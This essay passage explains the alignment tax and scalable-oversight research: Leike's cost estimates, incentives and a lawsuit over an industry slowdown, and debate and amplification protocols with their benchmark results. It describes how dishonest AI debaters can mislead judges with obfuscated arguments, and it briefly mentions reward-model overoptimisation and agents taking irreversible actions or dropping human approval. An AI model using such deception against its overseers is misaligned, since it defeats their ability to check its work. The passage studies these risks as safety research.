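| Performance tax | Ability lost through alignment | A lower score on a standard test |
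| Development tax | Researchers' time, computing and human feedback | About 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3 |
| Time-to-deployment tax | Delay between a pretrained model and a sufficiently aligned one | About 9 months for GPT-3, later about 3 |

The development figure is his rough guess at the cost of InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He thought most of this cost didn't depend on the size of the model. If alignment work costs $1 million, it adds 10% to the cost of a $10 million model but only 1% to that of a $100 million one. In practice, he expected companies to spend more on aligning a more expensive model.

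The delay fell from nine months to three because OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Leike didn't expect such savings to continue indefinitely. The method relied on people judging the model's answers, so it would stop working once models did tasks that people struggled to evaluate. Developers would then need a new method.

### Measuring lost performance in computing

A loss of four points on a test is hard to compare with a month's delay or a million dollars, so Leike measures the loss by how much extra computing the aligned model needs at run time to match the unaligned model's score. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%.

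One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n, in which the model produces n answers and the user keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers where the unaligned model needs one, it uses twice as much computing, so the tax is 100%. Leike also considers a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks. This model uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much computing as the unaligned model, so its tax is 30%. Leike calculates 4 × 10% = 40%, which mistakenly counts all four answers as extra, even though the unaligned model would also have produced one. The same method would give a tax of 200% in the first example.

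The conversion also depends on how well someone can recognise a good answer. Suppose the unaligned model solves 80% of tasks and the aligned one solves 76%, and that each new attempt at a task has the same 76% chance of success. With two attempts, the aligned model solves about 94% if the user can always pick out a correct answer. Making two attempts on a random 22% of tasks therefore brings the average back to 80%, for a tax of 22% extra computing. If the user checks the first answer and asks for another only when it is wrong, reaching 80% takes only about 5% extra computing. This does not count the work of checking.

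Extra attempts may not help at all if nobody can tell which answers are right, and they can't restore an ability that the model has lost completely. A model that refuses to discuss a subject may refuse on every attempt, and by Leike's measure its tax on that subject is then infinite.

### Could alignment research bear a tax of 1,000%?

Leike thought a 10% performance tax might be too much for a company selling a language model, because customers can easily switch to a competitor. He suggested that a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to win customers and everyone gains if researchers share their results.

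Suppose the alignment research for each new model would cost 1% as much as developing the model if there were no tax on the AI systems doing the research. A tenfold tax, or 1,000%, raises this to 11%, which a developer could probably afford. A hundredfold tax raises it to 101%, slightly more than the model itself. That might be acceptable in an emergency, but for a hundredfold tax to be as affordable as the tenfold one in Leike's example, the research would have to cost only about 0.1% as much as the model before the tax.

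He adds that the taxes must not grow much from one generation to the next. If each aligned model needed three times as much computing as the last to do the same research, work that began at 1% of a model's cost would reach 81% after four generations. But if researchers need to find only one solution that works for every later system, people just have to raise enough money to find it in time. If they can raise $100 billion, a tax that increases the cost from $1 billion to $11 billion doesn't prevent success.

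When Leike wrote this, the question was mostly hypothetical. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If alignment researchers used AI at the same rate, a tenfold tax would raise the cost to $26,400 a day for each researcher, or $6.6 million over 250 working days. A team of 100 would cost $660 million a year, or about $6 billion with a hundredfold tax. List prices are higher than a developer's own costs, but on these figures a tenfold tax looks much more realistic than a hundredfold one.

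However, the main limit may be human checking rather than money. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched researchers' judgment about what to do next at difficult moments 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% five months before. But if a person still has to check the results, ten times as much computing could produce ten times as much to check. Checking is especially difficult in alignment research, since a wrong answer can look convincing and there may be no test that exposes it.

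The same systems also speed up work on making AI more capable, which does not incur the alignment tax. Leike warned that if alignment fell behind, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, and that coordinating this would be very difficult. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause so that alignment research can keep up. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. He did so in early September, when the company published an earlier post on how AI was accelerating its research.

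### Why a company might not pay

Two companies can both want aligned AI and still not pay for it. Suppose each earns $50 million from similar products. Aligning a product costs $10 million, and a company that does it alone also loses $20 million of business to its competitor. Every unaligned product causes accidents that cost each company $15 million, because customers lose trust in AI generally. The table gives each company's profit in millions of dollars.

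| | B pays the tax | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays the tax | A 40, B 40 | A 5, B 55 |
| A doesn't pay | A 55, B 5 | A 20, B 20 |

If B pays, A earns 55 by not paying and 40 by paying. If B doesn't pay, A earns 20 by not paying and 5 by paying. A is better off not paying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Neither pays, so each earns 20, although each would have earned 40 if both had paid.

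In this example, paying the tax alone costs a company $30 million but saves it only $15 million in damage from its own product. If better alignment methods cut the direct cost to $5 million and the lost business to $8 million, each company would pay without any agreement. A $16 million fine for not paying would also work. Combining the two would work better, because a smaller tax requires a smaller fine, which companies would try less hard to avoid.

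There is some evidence that customers move this way. Leike notes that OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with safety restrictions that also hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. He adds that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways. Even a company without competitors has reasons to resist the tax, since a weaker product is worth less to its customers and every day of delay loses sales.

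Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* complicates the idea that outside pressure makes a company accept the alignment tax. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when they might be misaligned, describes a developer with a limited "safety budget", the usefulness it is willing to give up for safety. A developer that shares your view of the risks will use this budget on whatever reduces them most for the usefulness lost. But a company trying to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff will choose whatever satisfies them with the least loss of usefulness. It may give up a lot of usefulness and remain almost as dangerous. In the two-company example, a fine works only if the inspector can tell an aligned product from one that merely looks aligned.

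### The lawsuit over slowing down

The companies in the example could also agree to both accept the alignment tax. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four AI subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, claiming that an agreement something like this was illegal. They filed in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users.

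According to the lawsuit, most of the coordination took place on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asked the government to support a global effort.

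The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to make slower progress reduces the value of their subscriptions. In effect, they object to bearing part of the alignment tax themselves. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But in the two-company example, each company has reason to avoid slowing down alone. If the lawsuit succeeded, companies would need the government's permission to agree to slow down together, even though slowing down alone is harder for them.

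The plaintiffs' concern still has some basis. Competitors who are allowed to agree on a safe pace could also agree on one that saves them money, and customers would struggle to tell the difference. It is also unclear whether a series of public statements amounts to an agreement. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before starting. Senator Josh Hawley had recently said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption, and President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

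### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that alignment can make AI systems more capable, and has already begun to do so. If it does, nobody will have to persuade companies to pay for it. The essay's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed RLHF partly to align AI systems. It made models less toxic and much more useful, so every leading developer adopted it, including those with little interest in alignment. According to the essay, rewarding a model for each good step in its reasoning also made OpenAI's o1 models better at solving problems and more resistant to misuse.

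The size of the benefit depends on the baseline. One commenter objects that human raters usually reward answers for being helpful as well as harmless. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable. Suppose a model completes 40% of users' requests before RLHF, 80% after training for helpfulness alone, and 77% after training for both. The model trained for both is 37 percentage points better than the original but three points worse than the helpful-only model. A company that cares only about sales would choose the helpful-only model, so its tax is three points.

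The essay replies that RLHF inherently improves capability, and that developers would never have adopted it so widely otherwise. That is a good reason to fund similar research, since an alignment method that also improves the product will spread without a law requiring it, but it is weaker evidence about the tax on very powerful systems. Another commenter points out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average and still leave the easiest dangerous system easier to build than the easiest safe one. Yudkowsky's 2017 claim was about this kind of gap, and RLHF could have helped both of his imaginary projects equally.

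Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that some trade-offs between safety and capability are unavoidable. He compared them to a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other. Some testing before release helps developers improve a system, but beyond a certain point more testing uses staff and computing that could have made it more capable. An AI system that waits for people to understand and approve its plans will get less done than one that doesn't. Giving a system money and unrestricted internet access makes it more useful, but also makes any failure harder to contain.

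These dials don't rule out a negative tax. An alignment technique might raise a system's performance from 80 to 90, with humans approving its plans in both cases. The system's developer would adopt the technique immediately, but would still be tempted to remove the approval step if that would raise performance to 95. *The case for a negative alignment tax* accepts that such choices would remain, and claims only that better techniques can improve the whole range of options.

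Byrnes therefore thinks it is a mistake to reject an alignment proposal just because it has a dial. He would reject a proposal if its safe system could never match an unsafe system, however much time, money and computing it had, and would also be too weak to help with research on making superhuman AI safe. For other proposals, he wants the tax to be as low as possible. He hopes that a low tax and people's selfish interest in keeping control of their own systems would do much to keep the dials set to "safe". He left a blank in his list for the law or agreement that would also be needed. After a comment by the researcher Koen Holtman, he added that it would help if outsiders could check how each developer had set its dials.

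## Getting the result of long human deliberation at a lower cost, 2018 to 2026

In his research, Christiano tries to reduce the alignment tax on the kinds of AI that developers already build. He starts from an ideal that defines good behaviour as whatever people would approve of after thinking for as long as they liked. Nobody could carry out that much deliberation in practice, so he and others have since looked for ways to reach the same verdict with fewer resources.

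### Unlimited reflection as a definition

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the ideal as a utility function:

U(w) = how good I would think world w is, if I could first reflect in an ideal way

An AI system would then choose the action with the highest expected U. But the formula does not yet give a procedure for the reflection, just as defining the best chess move as the one with the greatest goodness gives no procedure for finding that move.

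In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) described a goal for an AI system based on a complete simulation of a person's brain. The simulated person would have access to enormous computing power, and the AI would adopt whatever values they eventually settled on. Given the brain simulation, a programmer could write the rest as code that would output a number for any possible outcome if it ran for long enough. Christiano didn't think this was an adequate solution, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely stated goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI system pursued it without restrictions.

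The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to calculate. It also objects that any mathematical model of a brain will be wrong somewhere. Christiano later raised the concerns that an AI system might be able to acquire power but not to reason about such an abstract definition, and that the definition depends on the decisions of hypothetical people who are very unlike real ones.

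### A tree with a million leaves

In 2016 Christiano described an ideal that is easier to approximate. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers any question they ask it exactly as they would if they had the same machine. The person is therefore consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. He called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the motivation is the idea that a good answer is what a human would say with more thought and resources.

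An endless tree is impossible, so suppose it stops after a fixed number of levels. Each person above the bottom level asks ten sub-questions, and everyone works for one hour.

| Levels below the first question | People at the bottom | People altogether | Working time, at 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,111 | about 7 months |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,111,111 | about 556 years |
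| 10 | 10 billion | about 11 billion | about 5.6 million years |

At $50 an hour, one answer from the six-level tree costs about $56 million. Nobody knows how many levels are enough. One optimistic guess is that a ten-level tree of people who each work for a day could start with no knowledge of calculus and reach general relativity. A sceptic replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

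That reply points to a weakness in the tree itself: a person who thinks for ten years can slowly learn a subject, but nobody in the tree works for longer than their allotted hour or day. Researchers disagree about whether many short efforts can replace one long one. Even the full tree therefore only approximates long reflection, and cutting it off at six levels makes the approximation worse.

### Iterated amplification: teaching a model to imitate the tree

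Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed to train a model to give the tree's answers without running the tree. They call the method iterated amplification. It repeats four steps:

1. A person splits a question into sub-questions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.
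3. The second model takes over the person's role and produces many more answers with the help of the first.
4. The first model learns to give those answers directly.

At first the main model's answers are random, so the person gets no useful help and the model learns to answer only the questions the person can answer alone. Once it has learned those, a person with ten copies of it can answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those next. If every round of training worked perfectly, six further rounds would produce a model that gives the six-level tree's answer in one step. No round would need more than one person and ten copies of the model for each question.

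Christiano and colleagues tested this on five small computational tasks. In one, the model sees a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to say where an item ends up after up to 64 applications. This question can be split in half, because applying the rule 64 times is the same as applying it 32 times and then 32 more. Amplification learned the tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, with about twice as much computing per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers.

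Twice the computing is a modest development tax, and the trained model costs no more to run. But a short handwritten program split up the problems in place of a person, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether people can split up real problems.

Iterated amplification is a lossy approximation of the tree, because a trained model only imitates its target. Suppose the model gets 99% of the simplest questions right, and each harder answer depends on ten simpler ones all being right. The model will get about 90% right one level up, 37% two levels up, and almost none three levels up. People could ask overlapping questions to catch mistakes, or the model might learn a more reliable method of its own, but iterated amplification does not guarantee that errors stay small.

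### Debate: following one path

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed keeping the tree but having people look at only one path through it. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In the six-level tree, Alice states her answer and the ten sub-answers that support it. Bob picks one he considers false, Alice supports it with ten more, and they repeat this down the tree. After six steps, they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check in an hour, so the judge does one person's work instead of 1,111,111 people's.

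Alice can't win by giving a false answer if Bob plays perfectly. If her answer is false, then either at least one of her ten sub-answers is false or they don't support her conclusion, and Bob can point out the fault. If her answer is true and she defends it correctly, there is no fault for him to point out.

Irving and colleagues give counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2^1000. She also has to say how many are in the lower half, which fixes her claim about the upper half. If her total is wrong, so is her figure for at least one half. Bob says which, and they then repeat the process on that half. After 1,000 halvings they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge does some subtraction and one quick test, instead of testing 2^1000 numbers.

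The general result uses some terms from complexity theory. A judge who works alone can answer the questions in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one AI system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can answer the questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters taking turns, the answer is yes if

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … the judge accepts

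where x₁, x₃ and so on are Alice's statements and x₂, x₄ and so on are Bob's. This is Shannon's minimax rule with only two possible scores. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of moves.

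Debate gives the judge the exact answer with less work only if both debaters play perfectly, and the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing to do so. In the prime-counting example, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take Alice around 2^500 steps, which is more than the universe can have performed. They call the complexity results "analogies only". For practical debates they rely instead on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where it holds.

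Later work has reduced the judge's share further. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the debate and the question a judge has to read. When the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob writes down the location of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. They also prove that almost no further saving is possible when the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each after seeing the one before, can reach at most 2^k different places, so the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits for a question of n bits.

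The debaters in this result are again all-powerful. So the judge's time was never the hard part, at least in theory.

### Making honesty affordable

In the 2018 version of debate, an honest debater might need exponentially more computing than a dishonest one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this disadvantage. One debater, Alice, writes out her argument in steps that a person could check, and the other, Bob, looks for a mistake. If he finds one, the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs only a little more computing than it takes to carry out the argument, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

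This also works when people disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and wants to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge only that study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

The number of ratings needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. If every judgment's probability is off by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points. An argument of T steps can have a K as large as T, in which case the method saves nothing.

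Even with a favourable K of 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million ratings for one disputed step. Researchers rarely try to minimise the constants in proofs like this, so a practical version could presumably use far fewer ratings, but it wouldn't have the proof's guarantee.

When people's judgments are consistent, doubly-efficient debate is an exact saving in human time, but the machines still have to write out and check the whole tree. A tree with six levels has 1,111,111 answers, which current models can handle easily, but one with twelve levels has more than a trillion. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also keep the debate running after training, with Bob watching for mistakes in place of a person. If his checking takes as much computing as Alice's work, the performance tax is 100%. In the 2018 version, developers could drop the debate after training.

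Some arguments are too long for anyone to write out. An AI system may reach a conclusion quickly using concepts that people don't have, and explaining it in terms that people can check might take vastly more steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives this as the reason researchers still want debates that explore only part of the argument tree.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

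In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trials of such debates, in which human debaters argued about physics questions in front of human judges, with one debater assigned the wrong answer. Some of the dishonest debaters' tricks had remedies. For example, a debater might make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement and question it separately, which is easy with an AI debater.

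They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a fatal error and neither side knows where the error is. Prime numbers again give a simple example. Quick tests can show that a large number has factors without finding any. Alice can still claim that it has none, and support this with the sub-claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one sub-claim is false, but to find out which, he would have to begin factoring the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a large enough number.

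The physics debaters' general recipe for defending a wrong answer was to keep choosing sub-claims that would probably be true if that answer were right, and that each had about a 50% chance of being true anyway. After ten such choices, about five of the claims are likely to be false, but each sounds like something an honest debater would say.

If one of the million answers at the bottom of the tree is false and Bob has to guess which branch to follow, he has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the false answer in any debate. On average it would take a million debates to catch Alice once, so following one path saves no work, just as random sampling failed with the list of a million names. The judge also can't reject every long argument whose steps Bob can't refute, because an honest argument can look the same.

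Sampling works much better if an argument's conclusion can still hold when a few of its steps are wrong. Suppose the conclusion is wrong only when at least 1% of the million answers are false. If it is wrong, checking 300 answers at random will find a false one about 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted for arguments that are either this robust or small compared with the computing used in training. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument.

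### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a debate in which Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false claim. Alice then chooses a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

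Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 points if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since she is right nine times in ten, she gains nothing on average. But if Bob gives only 20% to a claim she can show is true, she gains 0.8.

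In the last round, a human judges whether a claim is true. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with his own estimates for the next set of sub-claims, so Alice gains by catching him in a contradiction. The points at stake grow each round, so if an honest Alice loses early because Bob lies consistently, she can win back more than she lost when he finally has to agree with the human judge or contradict himself.

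The honest Alice is sure to come out ahead only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. If a claim needs ten sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to a 10% risk. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4.

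Training needs roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With six levels, that is 4,096 debates when ρ is 4 and a million when ρ is 10. Splitting each claim into two instead of ten doesn't help, because covering a million answers then takes about 20 levels. If both halves have to be true, ρ is 2, and 2^20 is again about a million.

Prover-estimator debate is an imperfect approximation that errs mostly by rejecting correct arguments. An unstable argument may lose even when it is correct, but the protocol doesn't need stability to stop Alice from profiting from false arguments. This is a problem for questions where every step matters, as in mathematics, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for those. The guarantee also applies only to average scores over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge is right about any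 particular one.

The theorem shows that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a good reply that needs only moderately more computing, but the proof doesn't give a practical way to find it. It constructs the reply by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential computing to obtain. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar reply. The bound on Bob's computing also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is 64 for two sub-claims and over a billion for ten.

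The way the first version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who joined as authors found and corrected it, and the revised version appeared in July 2026. Nobody would have found the error by running experiments, which somewhat supports the old MIRI argument that mistakes are easier to catch in a proof.

### What happens with real judges

The first debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a program that saw only those few pixels. The experiment tested whether opponents choose informative evidence, but neither debater could lie about a pixel.

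Experiments with language have mostly used questions about short stories that the debaters can read. In the earliest experiments, debate didn't make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then got a better result with human debaters. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they explained the difference by noting that their judges couldn't read the story at all, whereas earlier judges could look at it briefly. Their judges could also question the debaters and decide when to stop. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters, with both models and people as judges.

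| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 pixels | Program | Random pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Digits, 4 pixels | Program | Random pixels | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | One adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | No help | 48% | 76% |
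| Khan and colleagues | People | No help | 60% | 88% |

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* adds that judges became more accurate when the models had trained to win debates against copies of themselves. Training a model to be persuasive without an opponent did not improve accuracy. This is encouraging, since debate would be useless as a training method if better debaters were only better at fooling people.

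In all these experiments the debaters could see something that the judge couldn't. A debater who can quote the story can quickly expose a lie about it, but a quotation can't settle an obfuscated argument, because the difficulty lies in the reasoning. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that judges without access to a text did better with debate than when they answered without help. The results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. There is therefore good evidence that debate helps share information with a judge, but much weaker evidence that it helps a judge check long arguments.

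### Choosing how hard to think

Most of these methods start with one person's judgment, but AI systems often affect people who disagree. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, take as their ideal the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they had perfect information and unlimited time to bargain. One way to define it is to choose the arrangement x that maximises

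Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

where Δu_i(x) is how much person i gains compared with having no agreement. If one arrangement gives two people 4 each and another gives them 9 and 1, the products are 16 and 9. The first wins, although its total is smaller.

Real bargaining is slow, so Levine and colleagues propose that an AI system choose among substitutes that use fewer resources. It might simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone behaved the same way, or follow a rule people have already agreed on. It should pick the method with the highest expected product of people's gains, after subtracting the resources the method uses. Suppose that for two people, following a rule gives a product of 10 and uses 1 unit of resources, while simulating the negotiation gives 12 and uses 4. The rule is better, by 9 to 8. If both people's gains double, the products become 40 and 48, and the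 simulated negotiation is better, by 44 to 39.

That seems sensible, but the same switch would happen if somebody merely measured the gains in units half the size. The best arrangement in the original formula doesn't depend on the units. Once the formula subtracts a cost, the choice of method does, and Levine and colleagues don't give a way to set them. (They present the formula as only one possible version.)

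They tested the idea by giving four models different instructions for 240 decisions that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. For example, an agent may need a protected file from a colleague who can't be reached. Models told to follow rules used little computing but did badly on these cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computing. Models told to choose a method first came between the two. With no instructions about how to reason, the models used very little computing and were still reasonably accurate. Choosing a method first helped most clearly in the smallest model, o4-mini.

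The researchers decided the right answers themselves, using the outcome of an imagined bargain as their standard, so it isn't surprising that imagining a bargain scored well. Every substitute here loses some accuracy by design, and the hard cases show why the direction of the error matters. An agent that follows the rule too strictly may leave a file unopened, while one that is too confident about what the owner would have agreed to may do something irreversible.

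### Safety that improves with more computing

*The Sweet Lesson* argues that a good safety method should get better as developers spend more computing on it. The name plays on Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which observes that general methods able to use more computing tend to beat those built on human knowledge. Examples include debate, which can be made longer and deeper, and deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

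The essay also gives a reason to study unlimited computing that differs from MIRI's. Researchers can ask what a method they already use would converge to with plentiful computing, and whether that limit is safe. Experiments can then check whether real training satisfies the theory's assumptions. This partly answers Sotala's objection to MIRI's approach, because the ideal is the limit of a method that people actually use.

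However, whether more computing makes a system safer depends partly on which part of the system gets it. One commenter on the essay gives the example of training against a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. The predicted rating keeps rising during training, but beyond some point the answers get worse. A larger reward model narrows the gap between the predicted rating and the answers' actual quality.

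The safety gained from more computing also depends on the method. If AI computing keeps growing 3.3 times a year, as Emberson estimated, a brute-force tree with ten branches at each node could go one level deeper about every two years. If the computing required depended only on the number of debates, prover-estimator debate would gain about one level a year for arguments with a ρ of 4. For arguments that need all ten sub-claims to be true, it would do no better than the tree.

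## Alignment taxes measured on language models, 2021 to 2026

Iterated amplification and debate are still mostly experimental. Companies that sell language models align them with simpler methods, mainly training on examples of answers that people prefer. Since 2021, researchers have measured how much these methods reduce the models' abilities. Most of their results concern what Leike calls the performance tax, but there is also some evidence about development costs and delays.

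### The score before, minus the score after

Researchers usually give a model the same tests before and after alignment training and subtract. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the model's score on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. A result above zero is a loss of ability.

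For example, in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used about 44,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as more helpful. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Tax |
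|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 68.78 | 66.22 | 2.56 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 80.55 | 70.68 | 9.87 |
| ARC-Challenge | Reasoning about science | 83.62 | 81.57 | 2.05 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 66.46 | 62.80 | 3.66 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 84.91 | 76.27 | 8.64 |
| Average | | 76.86 | 71.51 | 5.35 |

In return, the model got better at recognising which of two answers people prefer. Its accuracy on new pairs rose from 61.64% to 65.40%.

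The size of the tax depends heavily on the choice of tests. Without IFEval and GSM8K, the average would be 2.8 points. It also depends on the baseline. Meta had already trained this version of Llama to follow instructions, so the 5.35 points cover only one more round of alignment training and exclude any losses from earlier rounds. Some definitions also ignore gains. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts the tax as zero whenever the score stays the same or rises, so a method that improves a model's reasoning gets the same result as one that leaves it unchanged.

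Some losses don't appear on ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and programming. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* compares 120 pairs of base models and their aligned versions on how well they predict 10,050 decisions that real people made in games such as bargaining. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In games with a single round, the aligned model predicted better about four times as often as the base model did. A likely reason is that alignment training teaches a model which behaviour people approve of. That is a fair guide to a first move, but people who have played several rounds bluff and retaliate. The loss would matter to anyone using the model to simulate customers or voters.

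### Early results: larger models and old text

The first measurements were encouraging. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tested a very mild form of alignment on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before each task, the model read a 4,600-word prompt of fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant.

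On two programming tests, the prompt made the smaller models much worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, so their tax on programming was negative. On Lambada, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced performance, and the reduction didn't depend much on model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions made far more difference than the prompt did, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a small tax on any single test.

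A long prompt also takes extra computation every time the model responds. Askell and colleagues reduced this by training the model once to respond without the prompt as it would have with it. This may have lowered quality slightly, since people preferred the model with the prompt about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues also warned that more intensive alignment methods might have a larger alignment tax.

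Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a more intensive method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To make InstructGPT, they first trained GPT-3 on answers written by people, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model in place of the human raters. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

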